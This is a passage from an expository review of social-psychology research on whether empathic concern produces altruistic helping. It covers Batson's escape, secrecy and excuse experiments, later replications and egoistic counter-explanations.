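| Imagine-other and no instructions | 18 | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.17) | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| No instructions and remain-objective | 13 | 0.45 (0.35 to 0.55) | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Imagine-other and remain-objective | 107 | 0.68 (0.61 to 0.76) | 0.05 to 0.67 |
| Imagine-self and remain-objective | 17 | 0.56 (0.37 to 0.75) | 0.34 to 0.65 |
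| Imagine-other and imagine-self | 19 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | −0.03 to 0.12 |

The corrections are for publication bias. Researchers and journals tend to leave disappointing results unpublished, so the published ones can exaggerate an effect. Nobody knows which correction is best, so McAuliffe and colleagues tried eight. The results were mostly similar, except for the comparison between imagine-other and remain-objective, the one researchers have used most. For that comparison, 90 of the 107 differences were statistically significant, more than one would expect from such small samples. The difference was more than one standard deviation in most of the experiments with Batson as first author, compared with 0.69 standard deviations in the preregistered experiment.

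The lowest corrected estimate for this comparison, 0.05, comes from testing whether smaller studies find larger effects and extrapolating to a study with no sampling error. If it were right, the standard manipulation would hardly work. McAuliffe and colleagues think this unlikely, because people without instructions felt about as much concern as people in the imagine-other group and clearly more than people who were trying to be objective. The imagine-other group must therefore also have felt clearly more concern than the objective group. This reasoning is sound, but it relies on only 13 comparisons between no instructions and objectivity, nearly all of them too small to detect the effect dependably. The same method gives an estimate of 0.36 for those 13, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

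These numbers probably mean that people in the old "high empathy" groups were mostly reacting as they normally would, while those in the "low empathy" groups were holding back. Mark Davis and colleagues found something similar in 2004 when they asked participants what they had been thinking. Those who tried to take a victim's perspective reported much the same thoughts and feelings as those who responded naturally. Only those who tried to stay detached often had distracting thoughts, such as thoughts about the victim's appearance.

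The two groups still differ in concern, so Batson can use them to test why more concerned people help more. But the objectivity instructions may reduce helping in other ways. People asked to stay detached may conclude that the researcher approves of detachment, and feel freer to refuse a request for help. Adding a no-instructions group would not remove this problem, since the objective group would still be the unusual one.

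The finding also bears on how common altruism is. McAuliffe and colleagues conclude that if concern is the normal response to hearing about someone's trouble, and if Batson is right that concern produces altruistic motivation, then such motivation probably contributes to a good deal of everyday helping. They limit this conclusion to fairly agreeable Westerners who have to attend to one person in need, presented sympathetically. Some experimenters have found that imagine-other instructions do raise concern among people low in agreeableness or dispositional concern, perhaps because those people do not take another's perspective by default.

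### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Some experimenters ask participants to imagine how they themselves would feel in the other person's situation. This "imagine-self" instruction also produces more concern than an instruction to remain objective, and the meta-analysis found little or no difference in concern between the imagine-self and imagine-other instructions.

The two instructions differ more in what else they make people feel. In 1997, Batson, Early and Salvarani had students listen to a radio interview with a young woman in serious need. Those who imagined her feelings mainly felt concern, while those who imagined themselves in her place felt both concern and personal distress. Eric Stocks, a psychologist who has studied both kinds of instruction, wrote in reply to Batson that imagining oneself in a victim's place tends to make a person feel whatever the victim feels, such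 as embarrassment or anger. If that feeling is unpleasant, the person may help just to be rid of it. An experimenter who uses imagine-self instructions therefore risks creating the self-interested motive that Batson wants to rule out.

### Avoiding empathy

Participants in these experiments have to listen to the story. Outside the laboratory, people can change the channel or cross the road, and they may do so to avoid feeling concern. Shaw, Batson and Todd (1994), in *Empathy Avoidance*, let people choose between two versions of a homeless man's appeal, only one of which was likely to arouse empathy. Some participants knew that they would soon be asked to give him a lot of help. They chose the moving version less often than people who expected a small request or did not know that any request was coming.

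A mere dislike of sad stories cannot explain this, because the story was equally sad for everyone. Shaw, Batson and Todd think that people avoided empathy because it would have made them want to help. An egoist could reply that they were avoiding guilt, since it is harder to refuse a man after hearing how he suffers. On either view, people expect empathy to influence what they do. (Batson and Shaw had already suggested that people who feel concern but find helping too costly may end the feeling by denying the need or thinking less of the person.)

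Later researchers found that people avoid empathy even when nobody is going to ask them for anything. Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, ran 11 online studies with 1,204 participants. On each trial, participants chose between two decks of cards and then saw a photograph of a person. In most of the studies, one deck required them to share the person's feelings and describe them, and the other required them to stay detached and describe something external, such as the person's age. Participants chose the empathy deck only about 36% of the time. They also avoided it when the faces were happy, so they were not just protecting themselves from other people's pain.

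Participants rated the empathy deck as more effortful and more unpleasant, and thought they were worse at it. Cameron and colleagues tested whether this explained their choices by giving people made-up scores on a practice round. In two studies, those told they were better than 95% of others at empathy chose the empathy deck about half the time. Those told they were only average at empathy but excellent at the detached task chose it 22% and 33% of the time. Perceived difficulty therefore seems to matter, although people may also simply prefer a task they were told they were good at.

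These studies concern emotional empathy, since participants had to feel what the person in the photograph felt, so they don't show whether feeling sorry for someone is also tiring. *Caring is Costly* reports that people also avoided compassion when they had the choice, and rated it as more mentally taxing than either empathy or detachment. In its last study, which used fuller and more immersive pleas for help, participants still preferred to escape feeling compassion, but no more than they preferred to escape being objective. The stronger avoidance in the earlier studies may therefore be partly due to the lack of context in their tasks. People also avoided compassion less for those close to them and found it less taxing, which fits the idea that concern comes more easily when people already value the person.

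## Helping to escape one's own distress

People who feel sorry for someone in need are more likely to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1987 meta-analysis by Eisenberg and Miller, which found this link across various measures of empathy. An egoist can easily accept the link, because feeling sorry for someone is usually unpleasant and a person may help just to make the feeling stop, as Hobbes said he did when he gave alms to a beggar. This explanation, called aversive-arousal reduction, is the most popular egoistic account of why concerned people help. To test it, Batson had to determine whether relief was the helpers' ultimate goal or only a by-product of helping.

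### Telling a goal from a by-product

Batson and Shaw compare Suzie's attentions to Frank, before the concert tickets arrived, to one equation with two unknowns. Frank would have learned little by watching her more closely, since she might have smiled at him in the same way whether she liked him or wanted a ticket.

An experimenter can do on purpose what Suzie's father did by accident when he gave her another way to get to the concert. She guesses at a benefit that helpers may want, then lets some people get it without helping, while others can get it only by helping. If far fewer people help when they can get the benefit anyway, many of them probably wanted that benefit. If they still help, and helping is a burden to them, they must want something else.

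Frank could compare Suzie before lunch with Suzie after lunch. In most helping experiments, each participant faces only one situation, and researchers compare groups randomly assigned to different situations. They can learn from this whether a motive was present in a group, but not which helpers had it.

The inference also requires that people believe the easier route to the benefit would work. A thirsty man who wants only water may queue for twenty minutes at a bar because he thinks the tap outside is broken. Critics later raised a similar objection to Batson's experiments.

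### Three paths from need to help

Batson and Shaw organise the possible motives into what they call a three-path model. Every path begins when someone notices that another person is in need.

On one path, the observer has learned from experience to expect rewards for helping, such as money, praise or the pleasure of thinking well of himself, and punishment for refusing, such as other people's disapproval or his own guilt. On another, seeing the other person suffer makes him anxious and upset, and he wants that feeling to end, even if he expects no reward or punishment. On the third, he takes the other person's perspective and feels empathic concern, and if Batson is right, he then wants the person's suffering to end for its own sake.

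A person can have several motives for helping at once, but one can be present without the others. Someone who makes a routine yearly gift to charity may be well aware of the credit she will get and feel hardly any distress. Someone who sees a gory car accident may be very distressed and give no thought to credit. The motives can also conflict. A man who comforts a badly injured stranger may earn gratitude, but he will probably become more upset than if he had stayed away.

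Researchers can separate these motives because different things would satisfy them.

| What the person ultimately wants | What would satisfy this desire | Does the help have to work? |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for helping | Helping | Often not, since people give credit for trying |
| To avoid punishment for not helping | Helping, help from someone else, or a good excuse | Often not |
| To end his or her own distress | Helping, help from someone else, or getting away | Yes, unless the person gets away |
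| The other person's welfare | Helping, or help from someone else | Yes |

On each path, Batson and Shaw assume that people, including altruists, weigh benefits against burdens and look for the least burdensome way to get what they want. A woman who wants her injured neighbour to reach hospital may ring for an ambulance because it is less trouble than driving him there. Her wish to avoid trouble is egoistic, but it exists alongside her wish for his recovery. If every way of helping is more trouble than she will accept, she may do nothing, even though her concern is real. When several motives favour the same act, their strengths should add up.

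### Two predictions about people who can leave

The psychologist Martin Hoffman made the case for aversive-arousal reduction in 1981. Empathic distress is unpleasant, he wrote, and "helping the victim is usually the best way to get rid of the source".

Batson agrees that personal distress makes people want relief, and *Distress and empathy* explains its effects with an ordinary theory of tension reduction. He also accepts that empathic concern is usually unpleasant when the other person is suffering. He denies only that people who feel concern help in order to stop feeling it.

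Escaping would end an observer's distress but would not help the person in need. Batson and his colleagues therefore varied both how easily participants could escape and how much concern they felt, which produced four groups.

Seeing someone suffer may upset even people who feel little concern for that person, and both theories assume that they want to stop feeling upset. If they are free to leave, leaving is easier than helping, so we would expect few of them to help. We would expect more of them to help if they have to keep watching, because helping may then be the easier way to get relief.

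The two theories make different predictions about only one of the four groups, the people who feel strong concern and can easily leave. If Hoffman is right, people who feel strong concern have an even stronger unpleasant feeling to get rid of, but leaving should end that as well, so they too should help less when they can easily leave. If Batson is right, they want the victim's suffering to end, which leaving would not do, so they should help about as often whether or not they can easily leave.

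### Elaine and the electric shocks

Batson and four colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1981. Their participants were 44 women in four groups of 11. Each woman believed she was watching another student, Elaine, over closed-circuit television, and that her job was to report her impression of how Elaine performed under unpleasant conditions. The women were actually watching a recording of someone following a script.

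Elaine tried to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals, and she clearly found them very uncomfortable. After her second trial, she told Martha, the assistant giving the shocks, that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them. Martha wondered whether the student participant who was watching might take Elaine's place. The experimenter then asked the participant whether she would.

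To vary how easily the women could escape, the researchers told some that they could leave if they refused to help, and told the others that they would have to watch Elaine through eight more trials. To vary concern, they gave each woman a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly completed. Its answers were either very similar to or very different from those the woman herself had given several weeks earlier.

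| Group | Aversive-arousal reduction predicts | Empathy-altruism hypothesis predicts | Women who agreed to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different from Elaine, easy escape | Less helping | Less helping | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Different from Elaine, difficult escape | More helping | More helping | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Similar to Elaine, easy escape | Less helping | More helping | 10 of 11 (91%) |
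| Similar to Elaine, difficult escape | More helping | More helping | 9 of 11 (82%) |

Ten of the 11 women who resembled Elaine and could have left offered to take her shocks. The similarity may have changed more than their concern for her, but they did not behave like people who only wanted to escape an upsetting sight.

### How much 44 people can show

The groups were so small that the difference between two helpers and ten might have been luck. An exact test can check this. Of the 22 women who could easily leave, 12 agreed to help. If Elaine's questionnaire made no difference, the same 12 would have helped whichever version they had read, and the number of helpers in each group would have depended only on random assignment.

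There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 of 22 women to read that Elaine was like them. In 660 of these, the chosen group contains exactly ten of the helpers, and in another 12 it contains 11 of them. The probability of a result at least this favourable to Batson is therefore

$$\frac{\binom{12}{10}\binom{10}{1}+\binom{12}{11}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{22}{11}}=\frac{660+12}{705{,}432}\approx 0.00095,$$

or roughly 1 in 1,000. Counting equally large differences in the opposite direction doubles it to about 1 in 500. Even 22 people are enough to make luck a poor explanation when the difference is so large.

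The sample is less informative about whether easy escape had any effect on the women who resembled Elaine. Slightly more of them helped when they could leave than when they could not, but the experiment could have missed a real drop. If easy escape had cut the true rate of helping to 50%, the chance of ten or more of the 11 women helping would have been about 6 in 1,000. If it had cut the rate to 75%, the chance would have been about one in five. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large drop but only weak evidence against a modest one. Some of these women may have helped mainly to escape their distress, but Batson's argument requires only that some of them had a different goal.

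The comparison between the two groups of women who differed from Elaine is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. Seven helped when escape was difficult and two when it was easy. The same kind of test gives a probability of about 4% that a drop at least that large would occur by chance, or 8% counting both directions. Batson relies on these women to show that people who feel little concern help less when they can easily leave. If none of the participants had minded watching eight more trials, the fact that the concerned ones helped when they could leave would prove little. One experiment with 44 people could not settle this, which is partly why the later experiments were needed.

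### Carol, Charlie and painful shocks

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Batson and his colleagues conducted six experiments on aversive-arousal reduction. They used two ways of varying how easily participants could escape and two kinds of need, so the results do not depend entirely on the scenario in which Elaine receives shocks.

Miho Toi and Batson published one of the experiments in 1982, and Oster (1991) describes the procedure in *The Effects of Personal Norms and Responsibility Denial on Volunteering to Help*. Students listened to a recorded interview with Carol, who had broken her legs in a car accident and fallen behind in her course. The researchers asked half of them to imagine what she was going through and the other half to attend to the facts. The students rated their feelings on a list of 28 adjectives and then had a chance to help Carol. If they refused,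 some expected to see her every week in their psychology discussion group, while the others expected never to meet her. Students who had attended to the facts helped much less when they did not expect to meet Carol. Those who had imagined her feelings helped at a high rate in both cases.

A student who had refused to help Carol would have found it awkward as well as upsetting to see her every week. The less concerned students may have helped in order to avoid that awkwardness rather than the sight of her injuries, so the experiment may not have tested distress alone. This does little to support Hoffman's explanation, however, because concerned students who would never meet Carol could avoid both by refusing, and most still offered to help.

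In 1983, Batson and another group of colleagues grouped participants by their own reactions instead. A social psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, describes the experiment. Women watched Elaine and men watched a man called Charlie. Some expected to watch only the first two of ten trials with shocks, and others expected to watch all ten. During the second trial, the person on the screen began to look uncomfortable and asked for a glass of water. While they waited, the participants rated their feelings, and the researchers classified them as mainly distressed or mainly concerned. The researchers then asked each participant how many of the remaining trials they would take over.

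Participants who felt mainly distress offered little help if they could leave early, while those who felt mainly concern offered more. When they had to watch every trial, the distressed participants offered more help than the concerned ones. This is hard to explain if concern is only a stronger form of the same unpleasant arousal, because the distressed participants seem to have been willing to do the most to stop watching. The weakness of the design is that it did not assign participants to feel distress or concern. Those who felt mainly concern may have been kinder or more dutiful to begin with, and may have helped for reasons that had little to do with what they felt that day.

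In another of the 1983 experiments, the researchers made helping much less appealing by telling participants that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". This time even the participants who reported considerable concern helped less when escape was easy, as Hoffman's explanation predicts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this result compatible with altruism, because a person can truly want someone's suffering to end and want even more to avoid severe pain. The researchers had expected it. But one might ask why concerned people helped more when escape was difficult, since the shocks would hurt just as much. The three-path model provides an answer, because on that model motives add up. A participant's concern for the victim may have outweighed her fear of the shocks only when combined with her wish to stop watching. Oster gives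 another explanation, which he attributes to Batson. The prospect of severe pain makes people worry about themselves, which prevents their empathy from producing altruistic motivation.

On either explanation, the altruism in these experiments has fairly narrow limits. It was strong enough to make people accept uncomfortable shocks for a stranger, but not painful ones. The result also makes the empathy-altruism hypothesis harder to refute. If concerned people help when they could leave, Batson can take this as evidence of altruism, and if they leave, he can suggest that helping demanded too much of them. To keep the hypothesis testable, researchers have to decide beforehand how much is too much, as Batson and his colleagues tried to do here.

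### Leaving the room and still remembering

A person who walks away from someone in trouble may keep thinking about it. Hoffman and the psychologist Harvey Hornstein both raised this problem in 1991, in different forms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops it into an objection to all the escape experiments. Batson had assumed that participants expected their bad feelings to end once they left. This may be true of people who feel little concern, but those who feel a lot may expect the memory to trouble them for the rest of the day, in which case leaving would not bring the relief they want.

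If participants believed this, an egoist would make the same predictions as Batson. People with little concern would help less when they could leave, because they would expect leaving to relieve their distress. People with strong concern would help in either case, because they would expect relief only from helping.

The objection is very plausible for people we love. Hardly anyone would expect to forget his mother's grave distress after leaving her. It is less plausible for a stranger watched on a screen for a few minutes. *Premature Release of the Prime*, a book chapter on the problem, mentions research suggesting that participants in the original experiments escaped psychologically as well as physically by leaving. But few people can be sure what they would expect to feel in such a situation, so it was better to vary that expectation directly.

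Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, did this in two experiments that again varied how much empathy participants felt. This time they also varied how easily participants expected to stop being aware of the victim's suffering, rather than whether they could get away from the victim. If concerned people had helped in the earlier experiments only because they expected the memory to trouble them, they should have lost their reason to help once they expected to be free of it.

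In both experiments by Stocks and colleagues, participants who felt more empathy helped more, even when they expected psychological escape to be easy. The researchers conclude that these participants were motivated to reduce the victim's suffering, not their own.

Participants in such an experiment may always disbelieve what they are told. Someone who doubted that she would stop thinking about the victim would have had the same selfish reason to help as before. But the results of the first experiment suggested that the wish for psychological escape may be an important motive for helping, separate from the one that empathy produces. If so, some participants must have taken the prospect of easy escape seriously, which is some reassurance. The finding also gives egoists some support, because it suggests that some people do help in order to stop thinking about another person's trouble, much as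 Hobbes and Lincoln claimed to.

These experiments do not rule out every form of hedonism, since Stich's hedonistic parent, who follows a fixed rule, would also have kept helping. But Stich described her to show that such a mind could have evolved, not because anyone had evidence that people have one. Researchers have now tested Hoffman's more specific explanation with both physical and psychological escape. It does not explain why people who feel more concern give more help to strangers in moderate need.

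Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), who were critics of Batson, listed the egoistic explanations he had tested, including the wish to escape aversive arousal. They noted that some psychologists remained unconvinced, but wrote that the empathy-altruism position "does appear to have won the war in important respects".

### Helping out of obligation

People who help when they could easily leave are not necessarily altruists. Oster tested whether a sense of obligation, like empathy, could lead people to help even when leaving was easy. He measured what the psychologist Shalom Schwartz calls personal norms, people's feelings that they are morally obliged to do particular things. People feel proud or secure when they live up to a personal norm, and feel guilty or think less of themselves when they violate one.

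In his first study, Oster used Batson's materials but only partly reproduced the emotional effects of Toi and Batson's instructions. In his second study, he compared students who already had strong personal norms with students who had weak ones, instead of trying to make some feel more empathy than others. He gave them a chance to help Carol when escape was either easy or difficult. The results for personal norms matched the pattern Batson had found for empathy. Students with weak norms helped less when they could easily escape, while those with strong norms helped at a high rate in both situations. Oster also measured students' general tendency to deny responsibility, which was not significantly related to helping.

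The students with strong norms may also have felt more concern for Carol, so Oster's results do not prove that obligation was the cause. But it could be, because someone who believes she ought to help Carol cannot fulfil that obligation by avoiding her. If she wants above all to do what is right, her motive is neither egoistic nor altruistic. If she wants to avoid feeling guilty, her motive is egoistic, but an easy exit would not satisfy it because she would know that she had refused to help.

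## Helping to avoid blame and guilt or to earn praise

A person who walks away from someone in trouble no longer has to watch the suffering, but other people may blame her and she may feel guilty. The escape experiments therefore left several egoistic motives untested. The people who helped Elaine might have feared the experimenter's disapproval or their own guilt, or looked forward to feeling proud.

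The desires to avoid blame and guilt or to earn praise are surely common, but alone they cannot explain why people who feel more concern help more. If refusing to help looks bad, it looks bad whether or not the person who refuses feels sorry for the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an egoist who appeals to fear of other people's blame has to add that people expect more blame when they refuse to help someone for whom they feel empathy. Batson and Shaw call such proposals "empathy-specific" and apply the term to guilt, praise and pride as well.

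They suggest that people learn these expectations as they grow up. A girl may learn from her parents that it is bad to ignore someone in need and worse to ignore someone she feels sorry for. She may also learn that acting on her sympathy earns extra praise. When she later feels sorry for a stranger, she helps because she expects more shame if she doesn't and more credit if she does.

### Blame from other people

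Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues (1981), in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation in the Empathic Mediation of Helping*, suggested why concern might make refusing to help more embarrassing. A bystander who does nothing can usually claim he hadn't noticed anything wrong. If other people have seen that he was upset, he loses that excuse, and doing nothing looks irrational as well as unkind. Archer and colleagues suspected that this had happened in the false-feedback experiment by Coke, Batson and McDavis, because the experimenter knew how aroused each participant appeared to be.

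They repeated it with 120 women at the University of Texas. Each woman watched a meter that supposedly showed her physiological arousal while she listened to a graduate student ask for volunteers for her thesis research. For half the women the needle hardly moved, and for the others it climbed nearly to the top of the scale. The experimenter told some women that he would monitor their arousal on another meter. He showed the rest that he had taped over his meter, and they later sealed their answers to the student's request in envelopes.

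The high reading increased helping only among the more empathic women who thought the experimenter had seen it. Archer and colleagues therefore concluded that empathy reliably leads to helping only when the social situation clearly calls for it.

Their data support a weaker conclusion. Most of the difference came from empathic women who offered very little help after the experimenter had seen a low reading. They may have thought it would look odd to volunteer after showing no reaction. The high reading also seems to have raised concern only when he could see it. Among the more empathic women he was monitoring, concern averaged 5.35 out of 7 after a high reading and 4.47 after a low one, compared with 4.72 and 4.89 among those he was not monitoring. The results for the unmonitored women therefore can't show whether greater concern leads people to help in private, because the high reading had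 not made them more concerned. These women also rated their feelings after deciding whether to help, while the monitored women did both at about the same time. Across the whole sample, women who reported more concern volunteered more time.

Jim Fultz, Batson and three colleagues addressed this challenge in 1986 with two experiments. In the first, every participant believed that nobody would know if she refused to help, and those who felt more empathy still offered more help. The second, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes in detail, varied both empathy and secrecy. Women read confidential notes from Janet Arnold, a first-year student from another state who was very lonely and hoped to find a friend. Some read them as objectively as possible, paying attention to how Janet got her message across, and others imagined how she felt. They were then unexpectedly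 invited to join a study of long-term relationships, in which they would meet Janet and occasionally be interviewed by telephone about the friendship. Those who were willing said how much time they would spend with her in the next month.

The researchers took several steps to make refusal private for half the women. Janet's notes came in a sealed envelope, and these women learned that nobody else would read them. They rated their feelings anonymously. They sent their sealed answers to the invitation to a professor who had apparently not seen the notes and so would not know that Janet needed a friend. Janet would not find out that anyone had asked unless the answer was yes. The other women expected the experimenter to read the notes and see their answers, and knew that Janet would hear of a refusal.

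The women answered on a scale where 0 meant no meeting, 1 one to three hours, 2 four to six, 3 seven to nine, and 4 more than ten. The table gives the average answers.

| | Read the notes objectively | Imagined Janet's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Others would know of a refusal | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Nobody would know of a refusal | 1.29 | 2.44 |

If empathy increased helping only through fear of other people's blame, imagining Janet's feelings should have made a difference only when others would find out. It raised average helping by 1.04 points when others would find out and by 1.15 when they would not. The women also offered less time when others would find out, the opposite of what we would expect if they feared blame.

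### The experiment repeated

In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) report a preregistered replication of this second experiment with 280 undergraduates. The original experiment, run in the mid-1980s, included only a small number of women. The replication also included men, who read a note from "Mark" instead of "Janet". The instructions and the secrecy mostly affected participants' reported feelings and beliefs as intended, but neither significantly changed how much help they offered. Participants who reported more concern did offer more time.

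The instruction to imagine the writer's feelings was too weak for the first of these results to count as a refutation. It raised reported concern by only about a third of a point, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations, less than half the uncorrected average in the meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues. Among participants whose answers were private, each additional point of concern was associated with offering about 36% more hours. If concern causes helping at that rate, a third of a point should add only about 12%. The experiment could not have detected so small an increase, because the 95% confidence interval for the instruction's effect on these participants runs from about 30% fewer hours to about 70% more. The experiment does suggest that the near doubling in the 1986 experiment was an overestimate, or at least is hard to reproduce.

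Other evidence on perspective-taking and helping is mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the preregistered internet experiment with 680 participants clearly supported the link between empathy and helping. But *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity in a Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game* reports a null result from a task in which one person divides money with another. That result may have little bearing on Janet's case, since the recipient in such a game need not be in trouble.

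McCauley and colleagues describe their results as a partially successful replication. How successful it was depends on how much the correlation between reported concern and helping can make up for the missing effect of the instructions. The correlation cannot show that concern makes people help. A conscientious student might rate herself as sympathetic and volunteer because she thinks she ought to do both. The 1983 experiment that grouped people by their own reactions has the same limitation.

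The correlation is more useful as evidence about blame, because the researchers randomly chose which students' answers would be private. Students who felt more concern offered more time even when nobody else would see their answers, and the link between concern and helping was, if anything, stronger in that group than among students whose answers others would see. A student in the private group would have feared blame only if she doubted the promises of secrecy.

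Some students do seem to have helped to look good. The researchers had asked them how much they express moral qualities such as kindness through their visible actions. Students who scored high on this measure offered more time than others when people would find out, but not when their answers were private. Secrecy therefore affected students who care about looking good, which makes it more significant that it did not weaken the link between concern and helping. Students who strongly endorsed a principle of caring for people in need offered more time than others mainly in private. McCauley and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine concern for needy strangers, but these students may also have been acting on the principle itself.

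### Guilt and excuses

A person who secretly refuses to help can still feel guilty, because she knows that she refused. Batson and Shaw admit that this makes guilt harder to test than blame. If people automatically felt guilty after every failure to help, only helping would spare them, and no experiment of this kind could separate the wish to avoid guilt from the wish to help. They doubt that many people are like that. Guilt is unpleasant, so most people will overlook their own failure to do good if they have a reasonable excuse. In 1988, Batson and his colleagues published three experiments that gave participants an excuse for not helping.

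In the first study, participants could pledge time to help a young woman in need. The pledge form showed how seven other students had answered. On some forms five had agreed to help, and on others only two had. The researchers wrote the young woman's story so that other people's pledges did not change how much help she still needed. Participants who felt little concern for her helped less when most of the others had refused. Those who felt a lot of concern helped at a high rate in both cases, although five refusals should have made it easier to refuse without guilt.

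One problem is that this excuse may also have made helping more attractive. When five out of seven have refused, a student has less reason to feel guilty about refusing, but she can also be prouder of agreeing. The two effects could have cancelled each other out.

The next experiment offered a less obvious excuse. Participants believed that another student was about to receive electric shocks, and they could divide their effort between two tasks. Each correct answer on one task earned them a ticket in a raffle for $30, and each correct answer on the other spared the student one shock. The researchers told some participants that the tasks were similar and equally well liked. They told others that one task used numbers and the other used letters, and that most people preferred the kind used in the raffle task. A participant in this second group could work for raffle tickets and tell herself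 that she just preferred that kind of task. The results again fitted the empathy-altruism hypothesis and not the guilt explanation.

In the last of the three studies, failing a test gave participants an excuse for not helping. Participants watched someone react badly to a series of uncomfortable shocks and could volunteer to take the remaining shocks themselves, but volunteers first had to pass a qualifying test. The researchers told some participants that most college students pass the test and others that most do not.

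When the test is hard, someone who wants only to avoid guilt can decline because she would probably fail anyway, or volunteer and not try very hard. If she volunteers, she will fail and the other student will go on receiving shocks, but nobody can blame her, because most people fail. Someone who wants the shocks to stop has to pass. Participants who felt little concern did worse when they thought the test was hard than when they thought it was easy, while those who felt strong concern did better when they thought it was hard.

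This is more convincing than a count of volunteers, since anyone can volunteer and then deliberately fail the test. The low scores are harder to interpret, because participants with little concern may have failed on purpose or just been discouraged by the difficulty. Either way, the concerned participants passed up an easy chance to look willing and avoid the shocks.

An egoist can still object that excuses may not work on people who feel concern. A student who has hardly thought about the victim may accept other people's refusals as an excuse, while one who has been imagining the victim's fear may expect to feel guilty whatever the others did. The second student would then have a selfish reason to help despite all three excuses, and the guilt explanation would make the same predictions as Batson's. The objection resembles the earlier one about people who expect to keep thinking about a victim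 after they leave. A fourth excuse would not be enough to answer it, so the researchers needed some other evidence of what concerned people wanted.

### Praise and pride

Two more of the 1988 experiments looked for such signs, mainly to test whether people help for praise and pride. Since only the person who helps gets these rewards, someone who wants them should be sorry to lose the chance to help, like the swimmer who is disappointed when another man reaches the drowning child first.

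Batson and his colleagues told participants that another person was about to receive electric shocks and that they could help her avoid them at no cost or risk to themselves. Some later learned that, by chance, they would not do the helping task. The researchers told half of each group that the shocks were still scheduled and the other half that, again by chance, the threat was gone. They measured each participant's mood before and after.

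If concerned participants wanted credit, those who lost their chance to help should have felt worse than those who kept it, even if the other person was now safe. How she escaped the shocks should not have mattered to them if they wanted her to be safe. Their moods improved more when she escaped the shocks, whether through their efforts or by luck, than when they could not help and knew that the shocks would go ahead. Participants who felt little concern showed no reliable pattern of this kind.

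The experiment makes it less likely that concerned people mainly wanted credit. But the task required no sacrifice, so they could not have expected much admiration, and losing so small a reward might not have shown in their mood. The results are equally consistent with people helping to share in the other person's relief, a selfish motive that either helping or good luck can satisfy.

The remaining experiment examined what people were thinking about while they decided. It used a method that the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop introduced in the 1930s, in which people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. They take longer if the word relates to something already on their minds. Participants heard about a young woman who had lost her parents in a car accident and was struggling to avoid putting her younger brother and sister up for adoption. As they considered whether to volunteer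 to help her, they named the colours of words of four kinds:

| Kind of word | Words |
|---|---|
| Reward | nice, proud, honor, praise |
| Punishment | duty, guilt, shame, oblige |
| The young woman's need | loss, needy, adopt, tragic |
| Neutral | pair, clean, extra, smooth |

Among participants whom the researchers had led to feel strong empathy, those who were slower to name the colours of words about the young woman's need were more likely to help. Slowness on the reward and punishment words was not associated with more helping. This is some evidence against the egoist view that concerned people help because they expect to feel guilty even if they have an excuse not to. If that were their motive, one would expect the most helpful of them to have had guilt on their minds.

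This is only a partial answer, because what people are thinking about is not always what they ultimately want. Someone who hoped to feel proud of herself would still have had to think about the young woman's troubles to decide how to help. Four words are also a rough measure of a motive, since a participant might have dreaded feeling like a bad person without "duty" or "oblige" coming to mind.

Each of these experiments has a weakness, but the weaknesses differ. Pride might explain why people ignored their peers' refusals, but it does not explain why they were just as happy when the need was relieved by chance. To explain all five results by guilt and pride, an egoist has to assume that concerned people expect guilt that no excuse would relieve, that they don't mind losing a small chance of credit, and that neither motive shows in the colour-naming task. These assumptions could all be true,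 but nobody has direct evidence for the combination.

### Punishment by God

The sealed envelopes in the experiment with Janet hid a refusal only from other people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Doris, Stich and colleagues point out that many people believe in a supernatural being who knows what they do and think even when they are alone, and who may punish them during their lives or after they die. Suppose some participants believed that God wants people to help those in need and is more likely to punish them for ignoring someone who arouses their empathy. They would have had the same selfish reason to help Janet in private as in public. Doris, Stich and colleagues call this the divine punishment hypothesis. They add that a similar hypothesis could be proposed about divine rewards, and that researchers have not systematically tested either.

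The hypothesis could also explain most of the results on guilt. An omniscient God would know that a participant had failed the qualifying test on purpose, and might not accept other students' refusals as an excuse. The mood experiment does not rule it out, since a believer who was never able to help has nothing to fear if the victim is safe.

Like other accounts of this kind, the idea that people help because they fear God's punishment has to explain why feeling empathy should raise the punishment they expect. Some believers may think that God judges people more harshly for ignoring someone they pity. But a Christian could just as well conclude from the command to love one's enemies that God cares most about help for people who arouse no sympathy. Unless believers mostly hold the first view, fear of God would make people help more in general without making those who feel empathy help more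 than others.

The most direct test would be to run the private version of the experiment with people who do not believe in a God who punishes. If fear of divine punishment explains the effect of empathy, empathy should not increase helping among them. If empathy does increase their helping, the hypothesis fails as a defence of psychological egoism, even if every believer helps out of fear. Researchers would need a more effective way of raising concern than the instructions McCauley and colleagues used. They would also have to ask about religion well before the experiment, so that the questions did not remind anyone of God. An egoist might suggest that people who have given up their faith still dread punishment without admitting it, so it would help to include people who grew up without religion.

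Just before asking believers to help, researchers could instead remind some of them that God is watching. If the hypothesis is right, the reminder should increase helping most among those who feel concern. However, the reminder could also make people think of their duty, so an increase in helping would be ambiguous.

Some indirect evidence already counts against the hypothesis. In research on religion and generosity, momentary compassion predicted generosity in several economic tasks among less religious people, but not among more religious people, who have more reason to fear God's judgment. If concern led to helping through fear of God, the link should have been stronger among the more religious.

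## Helping to relieve sadness or to share in joy

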